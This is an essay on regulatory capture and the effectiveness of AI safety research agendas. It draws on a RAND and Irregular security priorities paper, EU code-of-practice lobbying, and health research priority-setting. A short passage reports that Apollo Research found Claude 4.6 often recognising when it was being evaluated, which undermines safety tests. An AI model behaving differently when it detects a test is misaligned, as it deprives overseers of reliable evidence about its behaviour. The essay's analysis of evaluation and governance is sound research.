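A consultation has been captured if its result moved towards one party's interest and would not have done so under a fair procedure. A fair procedure here means one with open selection of participants, a scope they could challenge and weights that the convener fixed in advance. If a firm that sells tests of AI models attends a meeting that makes such tests the top priority, the firm gains. But no capture took place if a similar group would have chosen the same priority without the firm.

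The test doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on whether the party is a company. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that universities, lawyers, media companies and many other groups could try to sway a central AI regulator.

Scholars of regulation define capture differently. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose definition covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, a company's correction of a factual error in a draft law would count as capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use the term only when industry influence produces an outcome against the public interest. Their definition is hard to apply because the experts they interviewed named 14 different goals for regulating AI in the public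 interest. People would probably disagree as much about which research serves the public.

Comparing the consultation's result with what a fair procedure would have produced avoids this dispute. But nobody can observe a procedure that never took place, so someone has to estimate its result. An agenda can fail this test and still recommend worthwhile research, because the test concerns how a topic got its place on the list.

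### Expertise and self-interest

Industry influence is often justified. Wei and colleagues call some of it inevitable and desirable, since companies know things that regulators don't. For example, an engineer from an AI laboratory might tell a meeting that a popular safety test no longer works because models recognise it. If she shares her records and a university team reproduces the result, the meeting should drop the test even if her employer already disliked it, because any fair procedure would have given her evidence the same weight.

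If she offers only her word, the others have to decide whether to trust her. An independent expert might have confirmed her claim or shown that it was wrong, but there may not be one. Companies control the most advanced models and the data on how people use them, and they employ many of the people who understand them. *Law Proofing the Future* describes the resulting problem for policymakers, who recognise their own ignorance and seek advice from dominant companies that have a stake in the advice they give.

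People outside the companies often depend on them too. According to Wei and colleagues, academics need industry's computing power to study large models, and this can steer them towards research useful to industry. At a conference on AI ethics, one of their interviewees asked a small group of critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with the AI company DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

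A convener can make the two kinds of influence easier to tell apart by asking companies to submit their evidence in writing before anyone rates the topics. Everyone can then see whether a claim came with data, and whether similar claims from other participants got the same treatment. If nobody outside the company can check a claim, the convener can list an independent check as a research need in the agenda instead of treating the question as settled.

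### An agenda with disclosed conflicts

The test is easiest to apply when an agenda's writers disclose their interests as well as their scores. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) includes both. It covers how to protect AI systems from theft and attack, and how to defend against attacks that use AI. Most of its 12 authors work for RAND, a US research organisation, or Irregular, a security firm that tests and audits AI systems for laboratories and governments.

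They drew on more than 20 experts in four steps:

1. Researchers invited 30 senior experts to scoping interviews and spoke to five. These conversations informed a first list of 60 possible projects.
2. Fourteen people attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The organisers had invited them through individual outreach and professional networks. They proposed more projects, and each then rated the importance of every project from 1 to 5.
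3. Seven more experts, from about 20 invited, scored how much effort each project would take.
4. Two researchers counted the existing public efforts on each project.

The team converted the importance ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to reflect the wording of the scoring guide. A single 5 therefore counts as much as ten 4s. They then calculated cost-effectiveness as:

mean importance ÷ (mean effort × (existing efforts + 1))

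The "+1" stands for the new project, which would share the credit with those already under way. The table gives some of the results.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Guidance on responding to AI security incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
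| Public hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming specifications rank second on the published list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, after the resource hub, but third in the full scores. The list omits auditing protocols, which scored higher, apparently because they already appear among the ten most important priorities.

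According to the disclosure statement, Irregular sells both red-teaming and auditing, and these two recommendations, along with others on public-private partnerships and security standards, could expand the market for its services. Three of the authors work for Irregular, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the method, including the interview questions and the workshop structure. A fourth author, who did the work while at RAND, co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and some of the recommendations on agents match its product.

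Irregular could therefore gain from the result, but that doesn't show that a fair procedure would have produced a different one. Red-teaming specifications rank only 16th for importance among the 20 projects with published scores. They do well on cost-effectiveness because experts and researchers judged that they would take little effort or that few people were working on them. That is plausible, since writing a specification is much easier than building tamper-proof hardware. The project with the highest importance score is a national deterrence strategy, which only a government can provide. People who test AI systems for a living are also well placed to notice that nobody has set a standard for that testing.

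The ranking is fragile, however. A mean above 10 is possible only if at least one person gave red-teaming specifications a 5. If all 14 participants rated the project and one of those 5s had been a 4, the mean would have fallen by 90 ÷ 14, or 6.4 points, to 11.6. Cost-effectiveness would have dropped from 1.27 to about 0.82, moving the project from third to fifth in the full scores. A project's score also depends on how many existing efforts were counted, and finding one instead of none would have halved it. The researchers had to judge which efforts were large enough to include, and the published tables don't give the counts.

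### What the reviewers could detect

Gekker and colleagues had conflicts of interest, so RAND took the unusual precaution of requiring a review by independent experts with no financial stake in organisations that the recommendations could affect. The reviewers received the full disclosure statement before they read the paper. They had to assess whether the method could favour the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

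Reviewers with these instructions could spot a leading interview question, a formula that favors one firm's services, or a recommendation much stronger than its scores justify. This is better than printing a disclosure and leaving readers to work out what it implies, because the reviewers could still demand changes.

But 25 of the 30 experts invited to the scoping interviews did not take part, and reviewers can't know which projects they would have proposed or how a different group of 14 would have rated the projects. Reviewers also depend on complete disclosure. The disclosure statement covers four of the 12 authors and doesn't mention another who works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells cybersecurity products. The paper doesn't reproduce the reviewers' reports, so readers can't see what they objected to.

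The most informative missing check is a second ranking that leaves out the scores of anyone whose employer sells the services in question. Outsiders can't produce it because the workshop took place under the Chatham House rule and the paper describes participants only by sector and expertise, so readers can't tell whether any had such an employer. The organisers could presumably produce it in an afternoon. Until they do, the published evidence neither shows capture nor rules it out.

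### Influence before the meeting

A party can also shape an agenda long before anyone rates a project. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They asked which of 15 channels AI companies were using to influence US policy. The experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in ten and control of information in nine.

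Agenda-setting includes hosting workshops that define which harms count as important, and choosing how to measure progress. One expert complained that companies treat demographic diversity in AI-generated text and images as the main test of ethics, when it is barely part of the problem. Another compared arguing with companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side has more numbers and can always produce new ones. A research consultation that excludes policy questions, as Singapore's did, limits the whole discussion to technical questions, where companies have this advantage.

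A company can influence a consultation through academics without changing anyone's mind, by funding or promoting researchers who already sincerely agree with it. If the convener then invites the field's best-known people, it will tend to invite those the company helped make well known.

These counts show how common the concerns were among the interviewees, but not how much influence each channel had. The sample was small and came partly from personal referrals, and it included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewers also showed people a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, and the list may have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they warn that AI companies' control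 of narrative and regulation threatens the rule of law.

Health research offers more direct evidence that money affects which questions get studied. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, reviewed studies of this effect in several fields. They found 36, according to Medical Xpress' *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Fabbri told the University of Sydney (2018) that industry funding tended to shift agendas towards applied research with commercial uses. In the ten studies that looked at researchers' own experiences and perceptions, views on industry's proper role were mixed and tended to vary with whether the researcher accepted industry money. Fabbri and colleagues concluded that corporate interests can drive research away from the questions that matter most for public health.

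*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri's group, which examined projects sponsored by the food industry. Forty per cent focused on lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% on highly processed food. Even if every project were honest and competent, a reader of the results would learn much more about exercise than about highly processed food. A consultation that starts from the published literature inherits this imbalance even if no food company attends.

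The evidence is mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several studies that found no significant skew from commercialisation. It also criticises the methods on both sides, because interviews can miss outside influences that researchers may not notice, and studies that trace direct links to companies overlook indirect effects. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* cautions that much of the literature on alcohol research consists of scientists' opinions rather than measurements. The findings from health make it likely that company funding affects the choice of topics in AI safety too, but they don't show by how much. The incentives may also differ, since an AI company can lose customers if its products prove unsafe.

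### Company access to the EU's AI code

A recent European dispute shows that the test is hard to apply even with detailed evidence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary rules to help companies comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) explains that independent experts prepared the draft, partly from a multi-stakeholder consultation. There were 13 experts, and some 1,000 participants could give feedback.

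Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, argues that AI companies had far more access than anyone else. It draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Companies that develop large models attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said they never received the minutes despite a commitment to share them.

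In the general meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted for each other's questions. They couldn't unmute themselves, and they showed approval or disapproval with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible. The head of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen.

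The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's website, which announced a workshop for model providers, though the Commission may have meant that everyone could comment on the drafts. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people praised the process as inclusive, though they found its speed and technical demands a barrier. Google complained privately that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

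The clearest case of possible capture concerns discrimination. In confidential papers for EU member states, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the risks that companies must assess to an optional list. The third draft made that change. The shared wording suggests that the companies coordinated, but it doesn't show that their request caused the change. The drafters might have decided for themselves that the AI Act didn't support the stricter rule. If the drafters had published their reasons alongside all the comments on that point, outsiders could have judged whether the companies had the better argument or only better access.

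The code also needed the companies' signatures. Google had cast doubt on its participation, and Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. A civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" if companies refused. Even a fair procedure might therefore have conceded something to the companies. A research agenda that seeks binding promises from laboratories would face the same difficulty, because the laboratories whose promises matter most can demand the most in return.

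The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, had won an award as a Microsoft partner, and another belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about these ties. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could be problematic from a democratic point of view. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, a job in which they could weaken an argument just by shortening it.

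### Foundations and host governments

The third consultancy, the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, offers corporate members "input on CEPS research priorities" for €15,000 to €30,000 a year. Few organisations advertise influence over their research so openly. A foundation that pays for most of the work in a small field may have more influence than these members do, even if it doesn't ask for it.

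Bero (2018), who also worked on the review by Fabbri and colleagues, defines a conflict of interest as a circumstance in which a secondary interest risks unduly influencing professional judgement. Believing that human extinction matters more than discrimination is not a conflict in this sense, because everyone has beliefs about what is worth studying. According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, the evidence of bias is strongest for commercial sponsorship and researchers' financial conflicts. The paper compares sponsorship to a megaphone that amplifies views the sponsor shares. A charitable foundation has no product to sell, but it can amplify views in the same way, and its grantees have a financial reason to please it.

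In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, one foundation funds 60, and 48 of those work on topic A. Of the other 40, ten work on A. A convener that picked participants at random from the whole field would expect 58% of them to work on A, compared with 25% if it picked only from researchers the foundation doesn't fund. If most people rate their own topic highly, A will probably come out as the top priority in the first consultation but not in the second.

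A lottery across the whole field is a fair way to choose participants, so A's victory would not count as capture. The foundation shaped the field earlier, when it awarded the grants. That may have been right, if A was important and nobody else would fund it. The convener should publish the ratings of grantees and non-grantees separately, so that readers can see how far the result depends on one funder's past choices. If the foundation also pays for the consultation and picks its writers, there is much more reason to suspect capture.

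Governments that host consultations have interests as well. Singapore's minister openly linked AI safety to attracting business. An analyst could test whether this interest shaped the list by looking for missing topics that a host with other interests would have included. Military use, which came up in San Francisco, is a candidate, but the two meetings differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the host's influence.

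A government can also put pressure on another government's consultation on behalf of its companies. The US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. Fortune (2025) reported that European lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act feared the EU would weaken it under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. Co-hosting a meeting with a country that has different interests would reduce any one government's influence, but each host might then veto the topics that embarrass it, which would remove both sets of topics from the agenda.

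### Safeguards and what they cost

No single rule covers every channel, and each has a price.

| Channel | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A rater or writer stands to gain from a topic | Recusal: she gives evidence on the topic but doesn't rate it or write about it | The group may lose its best specialist |
| A funder influences the writers | An independent body hires the writers, and the funder has no say in the text | Extra administration, and some funders will refuse to pay |
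| One party has private access to the drafters | The convener publishes all comments and notes of meetings | Staff time, and less candour |
| Writers smooth over a serious objection | The agenda includes a minority report | The consensus looks weaker |
| Raters with conflicts tilt the scores | The convener publishes rankings with and without them | Little work, but a risk to anonymity |
| Companies alone hold the evidence | Outsiders get secure access to models and computing power | High and recurring |

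Recusal is less effective in a ranking than it looks. A rater who sells red-teaming can step aside when the group scores red-teaming, but still raise its rank by giving competing projects low scores. A convener can ask her not to rate anything, but in a field where most experts have some commercial tie, that could leave too few raters. A compromise is to let her rate the other projects and check how much her scores change the ranking.

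Comparing rankings with and without conflicted raters provides that check. Removing any few people from a small group will change the averages, so a change in the order does not prove bias. If three of 14 raters have conflicts, a computer can recalculate the ranking for all 364 ways of removing three people. If removing the three conflicted raters lowers a project further than removing almost any other three would, their views on it were unusual. They may still have been right, but the convener should ask them for their reasons.

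This comparison can reveal how someone voted. On the scale that Gekker and colleagues used, if 14 raters give a project a mean of 18.00, their scores total 252. If one rater has a conflict and the mean without her is 11.69, the other 13 scores total 152. Hers was therefore 100, which means she gave the project a 5. The convener can avoid this by publishing only the two orders, or by reporting the comparison only when at least three raters have conflicts.

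A funder that takes no part in the drafting still has some influence, because the writers may hope for its next grant. Paying the whole sum in advance reduces that influence only for the current project. The convener also needs someone to administer the arrangement. If a university took 10% of a $200,000 budget to do so, the consultation would have $20,000 less for travel and translation, which could make it less representative.

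The identical requests from Google and Microsoft came to light because campaigners obtained papers sent to member states. A rule requiring comments to be published would have revealed the requests while the drafters could still hear replies, but only if it had also covered those papers. Publication can encourage mass campaigns, in which one party sends hundreds of similar comments to make its view look popular. Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees raised this danger, but a convener can easily prepare for it by grouping identical comments and answering each argument once.

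Minority reports cost little to print and show a funder exactly where experts disagree. They also let a well-resourced company attach its objections to every agenda it dislikes. The convener could require signatures from three unconnected organisations and limit each report to a page, but this would not help people who took no part in the consultation.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements alone would curb industry influence. Wei and colleagues want governments and civil society to build their own technical expertise, with independent funding and public computing power. Fabbri and colleagues also recommend more independent research funding and strict rules for dealings between research institutes and companies, in addition to disclosure. These measures would reduce the dependence on company experts that makes capture so hard to detect,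 but no convener can fund them from a workshop budget.

A convener can at least keep people who stand to gain from the result out of the method's design. It can drop a rater's scores afterwards, but it can't rerun the workshop with different questions. In the security agenda, Irregular's staff could have given evidence and commented on drafts while a survey specialist with no stake in the field wrote the interview guide and the scoring formula. The specialist would have needed a few weeks to learn the subject and would have asked some naive questions.

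## Whether the agenda changes what gets researched

Even an agenda that no party has captured achieves little if researchers carry on with what they had already planned. An agenda is effective only if researchers and funders notice it, money or staff then move to the listed problems, and the resulting work lets someone do or explain something that nobody could before.

Suppose an agenda gives priority to safety tests that AI models can't recognise as tests. A minister's praise at the launch and 300 citations would show that people noticed the agenda, but not that it changed what gets funded. A researcher who has worked on such tests for years will happily cite an agenda that calls her subject urgent. In a field where most budgets are growing, even a rise in funding for these tests would be weak evidence that the agenda had an effect.

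### Measuring the movement of money

An analyst needs to compare funding for listed and unlisted topics, before and after publication. The figures here are invented.

| Topics | Year before publication | Two years after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | $20 million | $50 million | 150% |
| Unlisted | $40 million | $80 million | 100% |

Funding for the listed topics rose by $30 million. If it had grown at the same rate as funding for the unlisted topics, it would have risen by $20 million, so by this comparison, the agenda accounts for only $10 million of the increase.

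An increase in grants on an agenda's topics may not be due to the agenda. Committees tend to list topics that are already attracting interest, and applicants may describe old projects in the agenda's words. An analyst can reduce the first problem by comparing topics that narrowly made the list with topics that narrowly missed it, if the convener publishes both. To reduce the second, someone who doesn't know which topics made the list can classify the grants by what the researchers propose to do.

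Progress on the problem itself takes longer to judge. The convener can make it easier to judge by writing down beforehand what would count as progress. If the agenda calls for tests that models can't tell apart from ordinary use, the criterion might be that leading models correctly identify tests no more often than they mistake ordinary use for a test.

Few conveners check whether their agenda changes what gets researched. Synnot, Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Cochrane Consumers and Communication Group’s systematic review priority-setting project*, note that health researchers and funders increasingly consult others about their agendas but rarely evaluate the results. Even so, health research has much better evidence on this than AI safety does.

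### The James Lind Alliance

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative that began in 2003, supports partnerships in which patients, carers and clinicians agree on ten research priorities, usually for one health condition. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, describe its method in eight steps:

1. Patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group with an adviser from the Alliance.
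2. The group runs a survey to collect questions that people want answered.
3. It sorts the answers into a long list of 40 to 70 questions.
4. A second survey cuts these to 20 to 30, and the group checks that research hasn't already answered them.
5. A workshop agrees on the top ten.
6. The group publishes the top ten and the short list.
7. It works with funders and researchers to influence their decisions.
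8. It monitors what happens to the priorities.

The Alliance added the last two steps only recently, and they are less developed than the others.

Tatum's dissertation, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, examined 525 of these priorities. Seventeen per cent had led to funded research, or fewer than two in a typical top ten. Including other results, such as a funder's brief inviting proposals, raises the figure to 45 per cent. Priorities were more likely to get funding if they were nearer the top of a list, or if they specified the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. Precise wording may help, but questions about evaluating treatments were also more likely to lead to funded research, and these tend to be easier to word this way.

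Some of the studies behind the 17% would have gone ahead without the Alliance, so the figure doesn't measure its effect. Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had led partnerships, taken part in them or worked with their lists. Researchers tended to use a top ten to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. None of the interviewees reported a researcher changing plans to take up a priority, or dropping a topic because it wasn't on a list. Some researchers did say that a list gave them the confidence to persist with a grant application.

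This is far from proof that lists never change anyone's plans, since only three interviewees were researchers who had used a list without helping to make it. But two of the study's authors had long experience supporting such partnerships, and they still found no example.

### What the grants show

In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance Priorities?*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) matched 452 British studies to the 23 questions on a children's cancer short list. The studies had received nearly £113 million between January 2020 and July 2025. Every study fitted at least one question, and 365 fitted the top priority, which was to find "effective and kinder" treatments. That priority is so broad that funders can meet it with almost no change to what they fund.

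Five questions got no money. One was how to make hospital a better experience, with better food, internet access and visiting arrangements. It came sixth on the full list, and the children ranked it first.

Readers can also use the published figures to compare topics just inside the top ten with those just outside it. A study that fitted several questions counts under each one, so the amounts add up to more than the true total.

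| Priorities | Studies with the priority as a main aim | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 401 | £123.7 million |
| 6 to 10 | 22 | £5.0 million |
| 11 to 15 | 33 | £8.1 million |
| 16 to 23 | 10 | £3.2 million |

Questions 11 to 15 received more money than questions 6 to 10, so a place in the top ten didn't visibly attract funding. This comparison is rough. It includes grants from the year the partnership launched its first survey onward, so funders awarded some of them before the list existed. Drug side effects, which ranked twelfth, may also cost more to study than hospital food.

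Bish and colleagues describe a meeting with 16 cancer funders after the list was complete. The work the funders thought they were funding largely matched the work they thought someone should fund. Each could therefore sincerely support the list while assuming that somebody else would fund the rest.

A study from Iran comes closer to a before-and-after test. Iran's health ministry and 40 medical universities drew up national priorities for 2009 to 2013. Fakhri, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Iran’s research prioritization*, compared clinical trials that began in those years with trials from the five years before. The share of trials that addressed a listed priority fell from 62.5% to 56.4% for communicable diseases and was almost unchanged for other conditions, going from 32.6% to 32.8%.

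Individual topics' shares of trials changed a great deal. Trials on infections caught in hospital rose from 9.4% to 23.0% of communicable disease trials, while those on leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, fell from 18.8% to 2.9%. A ministry that reported only the rise in hospital infection trials could have claimed that the agenda was a great success. Tobacco use ranked fourth among the non-communicable priorities but got five trials out of 4,024.

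The fall in the share of trials on communicable diseases could be chance, because the earlier period had only 64 such trials. The ministry also published the list in 2010, a year into the period the list covered. But the figures show no sign of a general shift towards the priorities. Fakhri and colleagues suggest that broad subjects such as "diabetes" gave researchers too little direction, and that a list needs a plan for turning priorities into studies.

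The evidence from palliative care is slightly more encouraging. The charity Marie Curie (2017), which supports people with terminal illnesses, mapped research from 2014 against 83 questions from a James Lind Alliance partnership. Crooks and Best (2023), in *Addressing the palliative and end of life care research priorities*, then mapped grants that started between 2015 and 2022 against the top 11. According to Bish and colleagues, this update found some funding for the 11, but the first priority, care outside working hours, ranked only ninth for direct funding. The whole field had little money, receiving 0.23% of British health research funding in 2022, or £6.47 million, according to *Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care*.

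### When the people who write the list do the research

The best reported result comes from a network that set its own priorities. Paediatric Emergency Research UK and Ireland (PERUKI) collected 60 questions from its members and published its priorities in 2015. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that large studies have since addressed most of them and helped update national guidelines.

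The network could act on the list because its members run the studies. But they may have listed work they already wanted to do, and patients and families had no part in the choice. The list's success suggests that an agenda is easiest to carry out when the people who would do the work choose it, but also that such an agenda is least likely to change their minds about what to study. The network has since turned to the James Lind Alliance method for a new list.

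If the people who draw up a list of priorities can't do the research themselves, they need an organisation to keep pressing for it. One of Staley and colleagues' interviewees had led partnerships on two skin conditions, eczema and cellulitis. The eczema partnership had a national society behind it, but there was no such organisation for cellulitis, and that partnership lost momentum. Inviting funders to meetings wasn't enough to influence their decisions. Working with them afterwards on a call for proposals seemed more useful.

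That work includes explaining what the priority means. One funder issued a call without speaking to the people who had set the question, and worded it so badly that nobody could write a proposal to answer it. The partnership on young people's mental health wanted to know how parenting styles affect the results of treatment, but funders thought the question was about parents who have mental health problems themselves. An AI agenda that asks for research on "trustworthy agents" leaves far more room for such mistakes.

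Funders sometimes name the agenda they are acting on. In 2025 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) ran a rolling call for studies based on James Lind Alliance partnerships, advertised in Health and Care Research Wales' *2025/331 NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships rolling funding opportunity*. Naming the agenda in a call makes its uptake much easier to trace, though some applicants will have planned their studies beforehand.

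### Traces in AI safety funding

The Alignment Project is an obvious place to look for an effect of the Singapore Consensus. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched this international fund in the summer of 2025, a few months after the first edition of the Consensus. It funds research on how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and on how to stop them if they do. The Singapore Consensus covers both subjects.

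The fund began with £15 million. By 20 February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The same document announced the first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

Several people connect the two efforts. Yoshua Bengio, who helped plan the Singapore meeting, and Zico Kolter, another Singapore contributor, both sit on the fund's advisory board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The contributor list of the 2025 Singapore edition also includes three AISI employees and one person each from Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, both of which back the fund.

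It is plausible that the Singapore agenda influenced the research UK AISI wants to fund, but AISI doesn't say that it did. *The Alignment Project*, AISI's overview of that research, refers applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and doesn't mention Singapore. The Singapore planners drew on documents from AISI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so AISI may even have influenced them instead, or any resemblance between the Singapore and AISI lists may come from shared sources.

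AISI gives other reasons for its choices. It deliberately picked areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. In *Our priority research areas*, it adds that some topics have more detail than others largely because it or its collaborators have worked on them. A funder that looks for underrated topics has little reason to follow a list of what the community agrees on, and might even use the list to decide what to avoid. That would be a real effect of the agenda, but anyone who measured the agenda's effect by the money going to listed topics would count it as a failure.

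The closest thing to a stated link between the agenda and what gets researched is Teo's remark in Singapore that funders had offered to support the listed research. If the funders name the agenda in their calls for proposals, others can later check whether they kept that offer. The funders could add a box to the application form asking which priority a project addresses, as some British health charities do. A second box should ask whether the applicant had planned the project before the agenda came out. Applicants would have a reason to overstate the agenda's influence, so funders should promise not to use the answer when deciding on grants.

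### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

Moving money to research helps only if missing knowledge is the obstacle. The 2026 Singapore edition argues for more research, but it also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which complicates its case.

Sexual images made without consent are a clear example. The writers attribute the recent increase partly to commercial providers that lacked effective safeguards. A better filter would have made little difference if those providers weren't using the filters already available.

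Suppose that of 100 incidents, 80 happened because a company didn't use a known safeguard and 20 because no safeguard existed. Research that produced safeguards for half of the 20 would prevent 10 incidents. A rule or insurance condition that got companies to use known safeguards in half of the 80 would prevent 40. The real split is unknown, since the writers say only "many" incidents, but if it is similar, researchers could follow an agenda fully and still leave most of the harm in place.

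The remark doesn't apply to every problem on the list. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often stated that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions. No reliable test exists yet, so penalties couldn't make a company use one. Developers of downloadable models face a similar problem, because users can remove most existing safeguards.

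Research can also reduce the incentive problem by making safeguards less burdensome. A company that won't accept a filter that slows its product by 20% may accept one that slows it by 1%. A convener could therefore label each topic by whether no method exists, a method exists but is too burdensome, or a good method goes unused. Funders would concentrate on the first two groups. The third mainly needs pressure from regulators, customers and insurers, and perhaps the policy research that the Singapore organisers excluded.

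### Whether a fair procedure wins acceptance

The evidence so far concerns whether people act on agendas, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the procedure. Researchers can isolate that effect in an experiment by telling people about the same decision and randomly varying whether it came from a fair procedure and whether it gave them what they wanted. If the fair procedure increases acceptance even among people who didn't get what they wanted, procedure has an effect of its own.

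Political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues used invented scenarios and field experiments to test how procedure affects people's acceptance of public decisions. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), they report that procedure has some effect, but that getting the preferred outcome matters far more. They conclude that governments can gain little acceptance through the procedures available to them.

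That suggests a careful consultation may not win over the losers. This may apply to a specialist whose topic ranks last, since she has an obvious stake in the outcome. The James Lind Alliance had such a case with Lyme disease, where doctors and patients dispute the chronic form. The partnership couldn't recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, and some researchers seemed to think the partnership shouldn't exist. Seven years later, no British research had addressed its priorities.

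The finding applies less well to funders with no favourite topic, who may welcome a reason to choose one. Some charities told Staley and colleagues that the Alliance's process had helped convince donors that particular projects deserved support. But donors can value the process only if they know about it, and interviewees thought that few researchers or journal editors understood how much work went into producing a top ten.

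A convener could test whether reviewers defer more to priorities from an open consultation by sending the same ten priorities to 200 grant reviewers and asking each to divide an imaginary $10 million among those topics and ten others. Half would read that an open consultation had produced the list, and half that a small committee had. If the first group gave the listed topics $6.5 million on average and the second gave them $6 million, attributing the list to an open consultation would have shifted 5% of the budget. Reviewers may be freer with imaginary money than with real grants, but their allocations would still be a better measure of deference than an opinion poll.

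### How quickly an agenda dates

Thorough consultation takes time, which is easier to justify if the resulting agenda stays useful for longer. The two Singapore editions, 14 months apart, give a rough measure of how quickly an agenda goes out of date. The main text of each has 13 numbered sections. In the 2026 edition, 12 of the 13 continue a topic that had a heading in 2025, though often under a different name. The exception is the section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. By this count the agenda's topics changed little, although the writers started from the old text and may have kept headings that a new group would have dropped.

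Events in the previous year did much more to change the writers' sense of urgency. New AI hacking abilities had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. Chatbots had played a part in suicides, which led the writers to call for quicker and broader testing before release.

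An agenda's description of the field therefore seems to last longer than its ranking of priorities. In medicine, a whole list of priorities can last for years, and PERUKI's list guided its research for about a decade. Even there, *How should multiple myeloma research change in a patient-oriented world?* notes that no guidelines exist on how often to update priorities.

If a ranking stays useful for 24 months from the day the convener starts work, a three-month consultation leaves 21 months of use and a 12-month one leaves 12. The slower ranking would have to do 1.75 times as much good per month to match the faster one's total benefit. The evidence from medicine gives little reason to expect better procedure alone to achieve this, though a slower consultation might also reveal a harm that a quick one would miss.

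A convener can avoid much of this trade-off by separating decisions about scope from the ranking of priorities. Every three or four years, it could consult widely on which harms matter and how to divide the field. Each year, a smaller group could revise the ranking within those limits in a few weeks and publish its reasons and the comments it rejected. If a new harm didn't fit the agreed division of the field, any participant in the last wide consultation could ask for an early review.

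Funders' timetables matter as much as the pace of the technology. In early 2026 UK AISI expected to open a second round of the Alignment Project that summer. The new Singapore edition came out in July, which would have suited that round. By August UK AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. A convener that had rushed its consultation to meet the expected round would have given up time for comments and gained nothing. Conveners should therefore get a funder to commit to a date before they shorten the process.
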